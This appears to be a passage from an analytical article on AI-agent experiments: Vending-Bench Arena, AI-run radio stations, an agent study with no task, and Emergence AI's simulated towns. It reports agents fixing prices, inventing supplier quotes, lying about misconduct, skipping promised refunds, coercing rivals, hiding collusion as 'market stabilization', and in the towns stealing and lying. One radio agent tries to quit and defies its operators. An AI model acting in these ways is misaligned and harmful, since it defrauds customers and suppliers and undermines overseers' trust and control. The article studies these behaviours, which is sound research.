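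### Machines side by side

All the agents in the Arena run their machines at the same location. Andon Labs lets them cooperate and trade, but scores each one individually. According to TechFeed, they can also send each other emails and money. The rest of the setup follows the single-agent Vending-Bench 2.

Competition makes prices matter much more. A slightly more expensive soda loses some sales in the single-agent simulation, but customers in the Arena almost always pick the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). A machine that charges a cent more than its neighbour may therefore sell hardly any soda.

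The agents go by human names. In the July round, each agent knew its rivals were AI agents but not which models they were, so a Claude agent couldn't simply look for another Claude to team up with. The agents could also report a rival to the management for unfair behaviour.

The prompt gives the models strong reasons to put winning first. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a summary of Andon Labs' report on the February round, quotes an instruction to "do whatever it takes" to maximise the bank balance. The summary presents this as the only instruction, but the Vending-Bench 2 prompt is much longer.

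*Andon Labs*, a page of notes on the system card (safety report) that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test with rival agents. The prompt told them that only the most profitable agent could continue after a year and that the others "will be shut down".

It is unclear whether every round used both lines. If Andon Labs added or dropped the shutdown threat, some of the differences between rounds could come from the wording, since an agent that expects to be shut down if it loses has more reason to cheat. Comparing agents within a round is safer because they presumably all got the same prompt.

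### Why sellers agree on a price and then undercut it

In July 2026, all three agents in the Arena were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15, and promised they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. When the others agreed, it lowered its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch passage quoted by Reece (2026).

A simple calculation shows why this was tempting. Suppose customers want 90 bottles a day and always buy the cheapest, and machines with equal prices share sales equally.

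| Situation | Sol's price | Rivals' price | Sol's profit per day | Each rival's profit per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps the agreement | $2.15 | $2.15 | $19.50 | $19.50 |
| Sol undercuts by a cent | $2.14 | $2.15 | $57.60 | $0 |
| The rivals match Sol's price | $2.14 | $2.14 | $19.20 | $19.20 |
| A price war runs its course | $1.51 | $1.51 | $0.30 | $0.30 |

Sol would almost triple its profit by cutting its price one cent per bottle. But its rivals have the same incentive, and if they all keep undercutting each other, the price falls until almost no profit is left.

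Undercutting its rivals for one day earns Sol an extra $38.10, but a full price war then costs it $19.20 a day compared with the agreement, so two days of war would wipe out the gain. Over a simulated year, Sol would make more money by keeping the agreement if its rivals retaliate quickly, but would make more by breaking it if they are slow to notice or willing to forgive. Retaliation also matters less as the year runs out.

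If the prompt threatened to shut down the losers, the agents had another reason to undercut each other. No agent would be ahead if all three made the same profit, so an agent trying to finish first benefits when its rivals lose sales, even if it earns no more.

The calculation may exaggerate Sol's gain, though. If there were enough customers for every machine to sell out, charging less would have emptied Sol's machine sooner without selling many more bottles.

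### Opus 4.6 and its three rivals

In the February 2026 round, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded all its competitors (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) to join a cartel that charged $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and it congratulated itself when they agreed. When GPT-5.2 ran out of stock, Opus 4.6 noticed that its competitor urgently needed goods and sold it some at markups of 22% to 75%.

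Claude World also reports that Opus 4.6 sent its competitors to expensive suppliers and kept its own good ones secret. Futurism reports that it denied doing so several simulated months later.

The denial and the cartel were worse than the other actions. The denial was a lie, and the cartel made every customer at that location pay more. By contrast, any wholesaler sells at a markup, and few businesses tell their rivals where to buy cheaply. According to Inc., Andon Labs judged that Opus 4.6 was "highly motivated to win" and took concerning actions more often than earlier models did.

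Opus 4.6 also cheated when it had no competitors. On the single-agent benchmark, it got a 40% discount by falsely telling a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them. It was also ordering from other suppliers, and it placed only one more order with this one. It also cited offers of 50 to 80 cents for a bag of chips that no supplier in the simulation had made.

Opus 4.6 also avoided paying refunds to customers. When a customer named Bonnie complained about an expired Snickers bar, it promised her $3.50 but decided not to send it, reasoning that "every dollar counts". At the end of the year, it listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies and estimated that this had saved hundreds of dollars. By contrast, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 had been giving away snacks in Anthropic's office a year earlier.

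The unpaid refunds probably contributed little to Opus 4.6's record. It ended the single-agent year with an average of $8,018, $2,539 more than the previous leader, Gemini 3 Pro. If it saved $500 on refunds, that would be about a fifth of its lead. The invented offers may have mattered more, because a lower purchase price adds to the profit on every item sold.

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview went further than Opus 4.6, which profited from a rival's shortage by selling it stock at a markup. Mythos Preview made a competitor dependent on it for wholesale stock, then threatened to stop deliveries unless the competitor charged the prices it dictated. Controlling a rival's supply lets an agent set prices for both machines without an agreement. Mythos Preview also knowingly kept a duplicate shipment that the supplier hadn't billed it for.

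According to notes on the system card, Andon Labs never tested the final version of Mythos Preview because Anthropic couldn't give Andon Labs access. Based on its own tests, Anthropic expected the final version to behave at least modestly better, but no Arena result confirms this.

### Honesty and earnings in April and May

In April, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, drew attention to the result. According to Andon Labs, Opus 4.7 made up quotes when negotiating with suppliers, as Opus 4.6 had done, while the prices GPT-5.5 cited were real. Both agents received hundreds of refund requests for faulty goods, and GPT-5.5 paid all of them while Opus 4.7 paid none.

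GPT-5.5 took part in price cartels, which is easy to miss in accounts that describe its tactics as clean. It was still honest with suppliers and customers, which makes it quite different from Opus 4.7. If the average refund was about $3.50, like Bonnie's, a few hundred refunds would have cost GPT-5.5 around $1,000.

GPT-5.5 told the truth, paid its refunds and won in the Arena, but that doesn't show it won because it did so, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also differ in how they set prices and manage stock. In the single-agent runs, Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 and GPT-5.5 only $7,524, so those results don't support the conclusion that honesty is more profitable.

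Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 4.8 in May and found that it behaved much better than Opus 4.7 but earned much less. The lab found no instance of the deception or power-seeking it had seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Power-seeking here means trying to gain control over others, as when Mythos Preview dictated a rival's prices. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than its predecessors. In the Arena, it lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

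Most of its losses had little to do with its better conduct. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid over $9,000 for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty. It priced Coke well above its competitors and kept the price there even after sales stopped, justifying this as "premium positioning". It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run.

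Part of the problem was that Opus 4.8 reasoned too much. At the highest reasoning-effort setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning text as at the next setting down, so its context window filled up faster and the scaffold condensed the model's history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that it lost more information as a result. With less reasoning, it earned considerably more, though still less than Opus 4.7.

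Opus 4.8's honesty may have led it to pay suppliers more, however. Opus 4.7 negotiated prices about half those Opus 4.8 accepted, and one of its methods was inventing quotes. The posts don't separate the effect of the lies from that of tougher bargaining. GPT-5.5 cited real prices and still did well, at least against these rivals.

When Opus 4.8 did join a cartel, it was good at holding it together. After one agreement, it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". When a competitor called Eastport charged less than agreed, Opus 4.8 threatened the kind of retaliation that makes undercutting unprofitable. It wrote that it and another agent, Jordan, had far deeper reserves and that Eastport would "bleed out first" in a price war, but politely added that it didn't want a war for any of them.

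### Fable 5 and the count of cartels

In June, Andon Labs put Claude Fable 5 in the Arena with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 finished last. Over five runs, it was the only agent that proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did, according to *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. GPT-5.5 had joined cartels in April, so whether a model colludes can vary from round to round. Perhaps it depends on which model makes the offer, or perhaps five runs are too few to show everything a model might do.

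Fable 5 also returned to other behaviors that Opus 4.8 had largely dropped. It told a supplier about a cheaper distributor that didn't exist. It planned to sell stock to a competitor to lock him into "a dependent relationship", much as Mythos Preview had done.

Fable 5's reasoning about cartels was inconsistent. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in that run, it considered an agreement with a competitor named Owen because rivals were undercutting them both by pennies. It wrote that the agreement could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Andon Labs says Fable 5 rationalises its misconduct in this way more than any other model it has tested.

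The company considered five runs a small sample for judging how often Fable 5 colludes, so it ran 24 more. These are presumably its internal business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

That looks like a large difference, but chance could produce it. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, asks how often a gap this large would appear if both models were equally prone to form cartels. There were 13 runs with a cartel among the 24, and the test counts the ways in which those 13 could fall at least this unevenly between two groups of 12:

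$$p = 2\sum_{k=9}^{12}\frac{\binom{12}{k}\binom{12}{13-k}}{\binom{24}{13}} \approx 0.10$$

If the two models were equally collusive, about one comparison in ten would still show a gap at least this large. Researchers usually want that figure to be below one in twenty. The result is therefore only weak evidence that Fable 5 colludes more than Opus 4.8.

Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it many more opportunities to form a cartel. Suppose each email has the same small chance of leading to one, whichever model writes it. Opus 4.8 got through two-thirds of its runs without a cartel. With six times as many emails, the chance of getting through a run without one would be

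$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^6 \approx 9\%,$$

so Fable 5 should have formed cartels in about 11 of its 12 runs. It formed 9. By this rough estimate, the number of emails alone could account for all the extra cartels.

Andon Labs argues that email volume doesn't explain the whole difference, because Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was more than twice Opus 4.8's even after adjusting for total emails. This rate is better evidence of a real difference than the number of cartels, but members of a cartel need to email each other to keep it going. An agent that has entered more cartels will send more emails about coordination, even if it was no more likely to start one. The finding that Fable 5 made every proposal in the Arena avoids this problem, but it comes from only five runs.

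### Eleven broken truces

The agents in the July round were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. After Sol broke the agreement on a $2.15 price floor, the agents kept making new truces and breaking them. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports how many truces each agent broke. The balances in the table come from TechFeed.

| Agent | Final balance in the Arena | Truces broken |
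|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about $7,400 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about $7,000 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | about $3,200 | 1 |

Opus 5 broke 11 truces, far more than the other two models combined, but the count leaves out the truces it kept. An agent that enters 30 truces and breaks 11 is more reliable than one that enters two and breaks both. Opus 5's two rivals also seem to have been very forgiving, since it could break that many truces only if they kept agreeing to new ones. They may have missed some of the price cuts, or forgotten earlier ones when the scaffold condensed their histories.

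Breaking truces didn't determine the ranking. Sol broke two and came first, while Opus 5 broke eleven and finished about $400 behind. Kimi K3 broke only one and earned less than half as much as either, but that may be because it bought or priced its goods badly.

Opus 5 also told suppliers about better offers it had never received and ignored customer complaints that should have led to refunds. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* adds that Opus 5 tried to control its rivals by becoming their wholesaler and put threats in business emails. Opus 4.6 had shown most of these behaviors, and Opus 4.8 had seemed to drop them. The accounts don't give the number of refunds Opus 5 owed or paid, so its record on refunds can't be compared with that of Opus 4.7, which paid none.

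Days earlier, Anthropic had announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. This claim and the Arena result can both be true, although a report relayed by TechFeed presents the result as a challenge to the claim. A developer's audit typically averages over many kinds of situations, most of which give a model little reason to deceive, whereas an agent in the Arena can profit from a lie almost every day. The Arena result does show that a low average rate gives little assurance that the model will be honest in negotiations.

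Several news reports got the winner wrong because they mixed up two experiments. Opus 5's average of $11,182 comes from Vending-Bench 2, where it had no rivals and so no agreements to break. In the Arena, it came second. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* says that Opus 5 reached the $11,182, a record, in a competitive simulation, partly by breaking agreements with rivals. Vending Times and Retail Systems also connect the figure to the Arena. GPT-6 Astra's much higher balance of $15,515 is also a single-agent result, so it doesn't show how that model treats competitors.

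The two experiments even rank the models differently. Without competition, Opus 5 earned about $1,560 more than Sol. In the Arena, Sol came out slightly ahead:

| Model | Single-agent balance | Arena balance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | −37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | −23% |

Sol and Opus 5 both earned less when competing against rivals. Sol may have coped with competition better, but the uncertainty in Opus 5's single-agent average alone is about $2,100, and a $400 lead in the Arena could easily be luck.

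### How far the order to win explains the conduct

If the models understood that they were in a game, all these findings may be very weak evidence of how they would run a real business. People who lie in the board game Diplomacy are not usually liars in daily life. Andon Labs told the agents to do whatever it takes, gave them a score, and put them in a simulation where nobody could get hurt.

The models often understood that they were in a simulation. Opus 4.6 wrote about "in-game time", and Fable 5 considered skipping a customer's payment for this reason. After the February round, Andon Labs said it wasn't particularly concerned, because the setting was a simulation. But it thought the results raised questions about safety, because developers used to train models mainly as helpful assistants and now increasingly reward them for reaching goals.

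Board games are also an imperfect comparison, because Diplomacy players have all agreed to a game in which everyone may lie. The prompt contained an instruction to make money but no instruction to deceive anyone. A human employee whose boss says "do whatever it takes" would usually understand that this doesn't include fraud.

Models given identical instructions can apparently behave quite differently. In April, GPT-5.5 played the same game as Opus 4.7, under the same order to maximise its balance, but it paid its refunds and quoted real prices. The order therefore can't fully explain Opus 4.7's behaviour. Opus 4.8 supports the same conclusion, because it didn't lie to honest suppliers, although it seldom saw through fraudulent ones.

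Opus 4.8 was also often aware of the simulation. This weakens one possible defence of the game explanation, that Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 were simply better at recognising the simulation and would behave well in a real business. Fable 5's limits are also hard to explain this way. It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to, although a simulated insurer can't be hurt any more than a simulated customer can.

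*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* offers a speculative explanation for why Fable 5 engages in some kinds of misconduct but not others. Quiet price agreements and small lies in a negotiation are hard to detect, while insurance fraud is easy to detect. If training punished the model only for misconduct that someone noticed, it may have learned to avoid whatever is likely to be noticed, however harmful it is. Andon Labs warns against reading too much into one evaluation. A simpler possibility is that a model may find price agreements easier to rationalize, because fraud is wrong by definition while businesses routinely watch and follow each other's prices. Fable 5's phrase "market stabilization" would fit this explanation.

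The models' reasons for refusing to collude may have changed as well. Andon Labs quotes Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, as writing that "ethics and integrity matter more" than short-term gains from collusion. When Opus 4.8 refused to form a cartel with an agent called George, it wrote that the plan was "risky and probably against the rules". Another time, it considered whether it might be reported for colluding, concluded that the rules allowed it, and went ahead.

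Andon Labs concludes that Opus 4.8 behaves well out of fear of consequences rather than on ethical grounds. The conclusion rests on only a few quotations, and an agent that follows a rule isn't necessarily afraid of punishment. But the motive could matter in practice, because the Arena has a tool for reporting rivals, and an agent that weighs the chance of being reported may collude more in a market where nobody can report it. Andon Labs could test this by removing the tool in some runs.

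## Radio stations and agents left without a task

The vending agents could judge how well they were doing by their bank balance. Andon Labs also gave four models an internet radio business, which had a much looser goal and almost no listeners at first. Three of the four developed habits that had little to do with making money. In September 2025, Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien in Vienna, had given six models no goal at all. In both experiments, OpenAI's models kept producing things, while Claude models became preoccupied with their own situation. The other two model families are harder to describe.

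### Four stations with one prompt

According to Andon Labs' *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026), each agent started with $20 and the same instruction: "Develop your own radio personality and turn a profit". Andon Labs also told each agent in the prompt that, as far as it knew, it would broadcast forever. The agents bought songs, planned the schedule and spoke between tracks. They could also search the web, answer posts on X and look up their listener figures. In May 2026 the company wrote that the agents had been running for half a year, but its dates for Gemini's station begin on 10 December, about five months earlier.

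Petersson, posting as lukaspetersson in the Hacker News thread *We let AIs run radio stations*, called the project a test of which model runs a station best. He said the purpose was not to build good stations, which explains why the company left broken ones on the air. The company's post, quoted in the same thread, describes the original scaffold as a simple loop in which the agent picked a song, queued it, wrote some commentary, checked X and started again.

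GPT's station caused the least trouble. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* reports that its slow prose read more like short stories than radio, and that it often mentioned a song's producer and year of release. It named real political figures or institutions 1.3 times a day on average and never more than 11 times in one day, while each of the other stations passed 100 on several days. Petersson found GPT's station bland but perfectly behaved, according to Antena 3's *Patru modele AI și-au făcut propriile posturi de radio*. GPT-5.5 ran the station in May, presumably after an older version ran it over the winter.

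The Decoder also reports a vocabulary diversity of 35% for GPT, well above the others. This is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The ratio falls as a text gets longer because common words repeat, so the comparison is fair only between samples of similar length.

Gemini 3 Pro's introductions on its station were warm and knowledgeable at first. After four days it was short of material and started pairing historical disasters with pop songs. It followed the 1970 Bhola cyclone, which killed an estimated 500,000 people, with Pitbull's "Timber", and its reasoning shows that it chose the song for the line "it's going down".

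On 17 December, Andon Labs replaced Gemini 3 Pro with the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, and corporate jargon began to appear in the commentary. The catchphrase "Stay in the manifest" first appeared on 6 January. Four days later Gemini was using it 80 times a day, and by 14 January 229 times a day, about once every six minutes. By February all its commentary followed one template, which used one of eight show names depending on the time of day. The Decoder reports that the catchphrase appeared in 99% of broadcasts for 84 days. It also attributes the station's good first days to Gemini 3.1 Pro, although that model did not take over until 30 April.

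Claude Haiku 4.5 ran Claude's station until April. That winter it came across news that an immigration agent had shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis. It named her on air, condemned the White House and spent the rest of its money on protest songs. It presented Katy Perry's "Roar" as a song about "refusing to be silent". It also talked a lot about unions, strikes and work-life balance, and then about its own working hours. On 4 March it told listeners that the system was "designed to keep me performing", and it tried to quit. According to Antena 3, it said in one broadcast that the show didn't need to go on because no audience needed it.

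Claude was right about the audience at that point. Andon Labs sent automated messages of encouragement to keep the station going, but Claude treated them as orders from an authority and became more defiant. It also went through a spiritual phase, as Claudius and Seymour Cash had in their nightly chats.

Grok often failed to separate its private text from what it said on air. It read out LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and once announced the internal number of a programme block along with its UFO jokes. One segment was just the word "post". It also reported 56 degrees and clear skies about every three minutes for 84 days.

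### The changes in spring

Andon Labs replaced the models on at least three stations within a few weeks. It introduced Claude Opus 4.7 in April, and the new model was apparently more stable than Haiku. It introduced Gemini 3.1 Pro on 30 April, and by mid-May Petersson thought Gemini sounded the most human of the four.

Grok 4.3 took over in May and had almost the opposite problem to its predecessor. Only about 3% of its 5,404 messages contained anything to say on air, although according to The Decoder, the company thought those few sounded more human than ever. Its music was less varied. A Hacker News reader found that the station had played Darude's "Sandstorm" 228 times in two weeks. Another heard it introduce Miles Davis's "All Blues" over and over, and a third found it still doing so five hours later.

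The company had meanwhile moved all the stations to the scaffold it uses for its store and café, because it partly blamed the simple loop for their poor business results. Until then, only Gemini had found a sponsor, a startup that paid $45 for a month of advertising. Grok had announced deals with "xAI sponsors" and "crypto sponsors" that didn't exist. The public launch on 14 May then brought thousands of listeners. Claude and Gemini may therefore have improved because of newer models, a better scaffold or an audience. Only the December switch from Gemini 3 Pro to Flash seems to have changed the model alone, and Gemini 3 Pro was already running out of ideas by then.

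Shimabukuro (2026), in an article he wrote with ChatGPT's help, gives these figures from a follow-up that Andon Labs published on 7 July. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Station's model family | Hours of listening since launch | Revenue | Revenue per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 11,200 | $2,662 | $0.24 |
| Gemini | 9,700 | $1,948 | $0.20 |
| GPT | 4,300 | $586 | $0.14 |
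| Grok | 2,400 | $505 | $0.21 |

GPT behaved well, but this didn't attract a larger audience. Claude often acknowledged individual listeners, which may have kept them listening, while GPT engaged with them less. Some people also tuned in for the failures. The reader who first reported the "All Blues" loop noticed about ten others listening to it.

Listeners also caused problems for the agents, as customers had in the office shops. Shimabukuro reports that Grok treated someone who had paid one dollar as a major sponsor and mentioned them 131 times. Listeners talked Gemini into playing a Nazi marching song, for which it later apologised. Grok's station eventually got so bad that Andon Labs paused it.

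### Eighteen runs without a task

An agent running a radio station still has a job to do every few minutes, but the agents in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) had no assigned task. Each agent's prompt read, "You have no external task and can do what you want". The agent could store and search notes and send messages to a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply. It couldn't browse the web or run code. The scaffold treated each finished response as a private note and immediately called the model again with its full history. Each of the six models had three runs of ten cycles.

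Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three categories. In "systematic production", the agent sets itself a project and works through it. In "methodological self-inquiry", it runs experiments on its own behaviour. In "recursive conceptualization", it philosophises about its own nature.

| Model | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Project | Project | Project |
| o3 | Project | Project | Project |
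| Claude Opus 4.1 | Philosophy | Philosophy | Philosophy |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Philosophy | Self-experiment | Self-experiment |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Philosophy | Self-experiment | Philosophy |
| Grok 4 | Philosophy | Self-experiment | Project |

In one run, o3 recalled what it knew about ant colonies and invented an algorithm in which ants also leave a repellent scent. It wrote a program to test the idea but couldn't run it, so it traced the steps by hand and found four bugs. In its self-experiment, Gemini predicted that it would start the next cycle by messaging the operator. It opened its notes instead and called this a "fascinating result". Opus began one run with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced, and applied it to itself.

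The OpenAI result is hard to put down to luck. Seven of the 18 runs were projects. If those seven had fallen on the runs at random, the chance that they would include all six OpenAI runs is

$$\frac{\binom{12}{1}}{\binom{18}{7}} = \frac{12}{31{,}824} \approx \frac{1}{2{,}650}.$$

Even after allowing for the 15 pairs of models that could have stood out in this way, the chance is about 1 in 180. Opus's three philosophical runs are weaker evidence. By the same calculation, a given model would be philosophical in all three runs about 4% of the time, and any of the six models could have done so. Szeider describes the behaviour of GPT-5, o3 and Opus as deterministic, but a model that philosophises only half the time would still have a one in eight chance of doing so in all three runs.

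The setup may also have made the runs more alike. Szeider used a low temperature, between 0 and 0.2, which limits the randomness in a model's choice of words. Low settings don't guarantee uniform results, however, since Grok's runs at 0 fell into all three categories.

The operator also influenced some runs. Opus sent 7.7 messages per run and Sonnet 8.3, against 0.7 for o3. When the operator questioned a link that Opus had drawn to Gödel's theorems, Opus switched from philosophical analogies to scientific theories. Later it asked whether their exchange was a game that could be won, and the operator replied that it couldn't be an infinite one, "since I'm mortal". Opus spent the end of the run on how finitude creates meaning. The operator was steering an existing interest in philosophy, since Opus had chosen the Ship of Theseus in the first cycle. The prompt's emphasis on the agent's existence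 "in cycles" may have contributed, though GPT-5 and o3 got the same prompt and built things instead.

### What the two cases say about each family

The findings from the two cases are most consistent for OpenAI's models. GPT-5 and o3 gave themselves work, and the GPT station did its work for months without incident. The same tendency to invent work could explain o3's spreadsheets in the AI Village, where it already had an assignment but made up a different one.

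The results agree less closely for Claude. Szeider's Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 agents wrote mostly about themselves, and Haiku 4.5, running the radio station, ended up talking about its own working conditions. But none of Szeider's agents complained about their existence or their limits, while Haiku tried to resign. Szeider's ten cycles may have been too few for complaints to develop, or Haiku may have needed a news story about injustice to prompt its protest. The published accounts report no similar crisis when Opus 4.7 later ran the same station, so the protest seems more characteristic of Haiku 4.5 than of Claude models in general.

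Gemini and Grok did not behave in clearly similar ways across the two settings. Without a task, Gemini 2.5 Pro examined itself with some care, while Gemini 3 Flash recited a template on the radio. Grok 4 was the most varied model in the no-task study but stayed coherent within each run, while Grok's radio station rarely got beyond the weather. The two settings also involved different versions of each model and records of different lengths.

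Each model family had only one radio station, a limitation that more airtime would not fix. A commenter in the discussion that lukaspetersson started pointed out that a single run may drift in any direction, so the four personalities could be noise. Andon Labs considers Claude's choice of cause "probably arbitrary" and thinks a different news cycle would have radicalised it about something else, but this prediction is based on one run. A second Haiku station started in another month could have tested it.

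### How a phrase becomes a habit

An agent's earlier output goes back into its prompt, and language models tend to continue patterns in their prompts. A phrase that appears once by chance is therefore slightly more likely to appear again, and each repetition adds another example to the prompt.

A simple model shows how sensitive this process can be. Suppose a station would use a certain phrase in a fraction *b* of its segments if it had never seen it before. Let *f* be the share of recent segments in the prompt that contain the phrase, and *m* the strength with which the model copies them, from 0 to 1. The chance that the next segment contains the phrase is then *b* + *mf*, and the habit stops growing when that chance equals *f*:

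$$f = \frac{b}{1-m}$$

With *b* at 1%, a model with a copying strength of 0.5 uses the phrase in 2% of its segments. The share rises to 10% at a strength of 0.9, 50% at 0.98, and 100% at 0.99. Two models with nearly the same copying strength could therefore sound very different after a month. Real agents are more complicated, and neither Andon Labs nor Szeider tested this explanation, but the rise of "Stay in the manifest" from nothing to nearly every broadcast is what we would expect if it were correct.

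Szeider's study contains evidence that an agent's history can change what a model writes. After the tenth cycle, he gave each of the 18 histories to each of the six models and asked the model to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (something like a mature human's). The ratings reveal little about whether the models have experience, but they varied with the history. Grok's average rating was 1.0 with histories from its own runs and 9.3 with Sonnet's. Gemini's was 8.3 with its own and 1.0 with o3's. GPT-5's average never exceeded 3.7 with any model's histories.

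The ratings of Grok and Gemini shifted most, and the radio stations run by models from the same two developers repeated themselves worst. These developers' models may copy their context more readily. But with four model families, the same two would rank highest in both cases by chance one time in six, and the stations ran different versions of the models.

A task can interrupt the process by bringing in text the agent didn't write, such as a supplier's refusal or a report of falling sales. The stations received little outside text before May because there was hardly anyone to complain. Claude read the news, but it chose what to search for, so an interest in one story could lead it to more material on the same story. In the AI Village, Gemini 2.5 Pro's notes about bugs similarly influenced how it interpreted the next misclick.

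To catch repetition, Szeider's scaffold compared an agent's reflections across cycles and notified the agent when they became too similar, but this rarely happened within ten cycles. Gemini 3 Flash first said its catchphrase after 20 days on the air. On Grok's station, a listener's request for more variety, sent with a donation, seems to have served as a similar warning. Grok then played a tune by Bill Evans, the pianist on "All Blues".

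## Simulated towns run by different models

In the spring of 2026, the New York company Emergence AI put agents into simulated towns where they had to earn credits to stay alive and could rob their neighbours. Ten agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 all survived for 15 days without committing a crime, while ten running on Grok 4.1 Fast all died within about four days. The Gemini agents committed crimes as fast as the Grok agents but all survived, and the Claude agents lied to each other about money. Survival and crime may therefore not be a reliable test of a model's character, although news reports often treated them as one.

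### Five copies of one town

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns with ten agents each. All five had the same map, tools, rules and ten roles, such as resource strategist and conflict mediator. They also followed New York's time and weather and received the same news. Earlier simulated towns, such as Stanford's Smallville in 2023, ran on a single model, so they couldn't be used to compare models from different developers.

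Four of the towns ran on one model each: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini, and Grok 4.1 Fast in its "non-reasoning" variant, which answers without working through a problem first. The fifth town mixed two Claude agents, two GPT-5-mini agents, three Grok agents and three Gemini agents.

The company chose cheap models because ten agents running for 15 days use a lot of text. The paper describes the four models as matched by cost tier, but they probably weren't equally capable. Sonnet is Anthropic's middle size, above Haiku, whereas GPT-5-mini is a smaller version of GPT-5. Gemini 3 Flash scores 150.7 on Epoch AI's capability index, about the same as the full-size GPT-5. OpenAI's agents were therefore at a disadvantage, and their failures may reflect the model's small size more than any trait OpenAI's models share.

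An agent had to keep its energy above zero to stay alive. Energy fell constantly, and recharging it at home cost credits. Each agent started with three credits. Every few days, it could present its recent achievements to earn more, and its neighbours voted on who deserved a grant. It could also ask for a gift or steal. A thief took everything the victim had, up to ten credits.

Theft, violence and arson were illegal, but agents had a working tool for each. The prompt also encouraged violence by listing punching and intimidation among the ways to raise "influence", one of the agents' needs, but then added that physical violence was criminal. The conflict mediator's role description recommended "physical confrontations", and the intelligence specialist's included "Take what you can". The towns therefore tested how a model handles conflicting instructions, as the Vending-Bench Arena did with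 its order to "do whatever it takes".

The paper is less clear about whether lying was illegal. It lists deception among the forbidden acts but also describes it as misconduct that breaks no explicit rule. The prompts and constitution printed in the paper don't ban it.

### How the towns scored

The paper has eleven measures. Those most useful for comparing the towns work as follows:

- Survival is the number of agents alive at the end.
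- Crimes are punches, thefts and arsons that succeeded. Failed attempts don't count, so a clumsy thief looks more law-abiding than a skilful one.
- Approval is the share of all votes that were in favour. Akkil and colleagues regard 55–85% as healthy, less as gridlock and more as rubber-stamping.
- Constitutional growth is the number of articles the agents added, whether or not anyone obeyed them.
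- Activity includes the share of buildings that at least three agents visited, the share of 117 non-criminal tools that at least three agents used, and the number of blog and billboard posts.
- For confirmed lies, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, searched every logged action for deception. The researchers then checked its suspicions against the records of credits, votes and actions, and counted only what the records confirmed.

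| | Claude | Gemini | Grok | GPT-5-mini | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alive at the end | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Crimes | 0 | 683 | 183 | 2 | 352 |
| Votes in favour | 98% | 55–85% | high | no votes | near 55% |
| New constitutional articles | 32 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Buildings visited | 88% | 94% | 65% | 24% | 100% |
| Tools in common use | 73% | 77% | 56% | 21% | 82% |
| Public posts | 249 | 281 | 18 | 12 | 360 |
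| Confirmed lies | 18 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 12 |

The crime totals come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a post on Emergence AI's website. The post places the Grok town's votes in the healthy range, which conflicts with the paper. The activity figures are biased towards towns that lasted, since agents that die in the first week have little time to explore.

### Why the Grok town died

In the Grok town, violence began within hours. The intelligence specialist, Blackbox, punched the conflict mediator, Anchor, which punched back at once. A little over an hour later, the resource strategist, Flora, stole Anchor's credits. Five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day. Antena 3's *Un experiment șocant arată cum agenții AI se îndrăgostesc, incendiază orașe* reports more than 100 assaults and six arsons in all.

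The Grok agents' crime rate is not enough to show that they died from fighting each other. They committed 183 crimes in four days, or about 46 a day. The Gemini agents committed crimes at about the same rate for 15 days, 683 in total, and none of them died.

According to the paper, an agent dies only when it runs out of energy or the town votes to remove it, so a punch can't kill directly. Theft can leave a victim unable to recharge, but the thief gains the credits. One Grok agent, Mira, held about 15 credits while it told others that its energy was at 0% and begged for one more credit. It never recharged. A single case can't explain ten deaths, but it suggests that some Grok agents died because they managed their energy badly. A version that reasons before acting might have managed it better.

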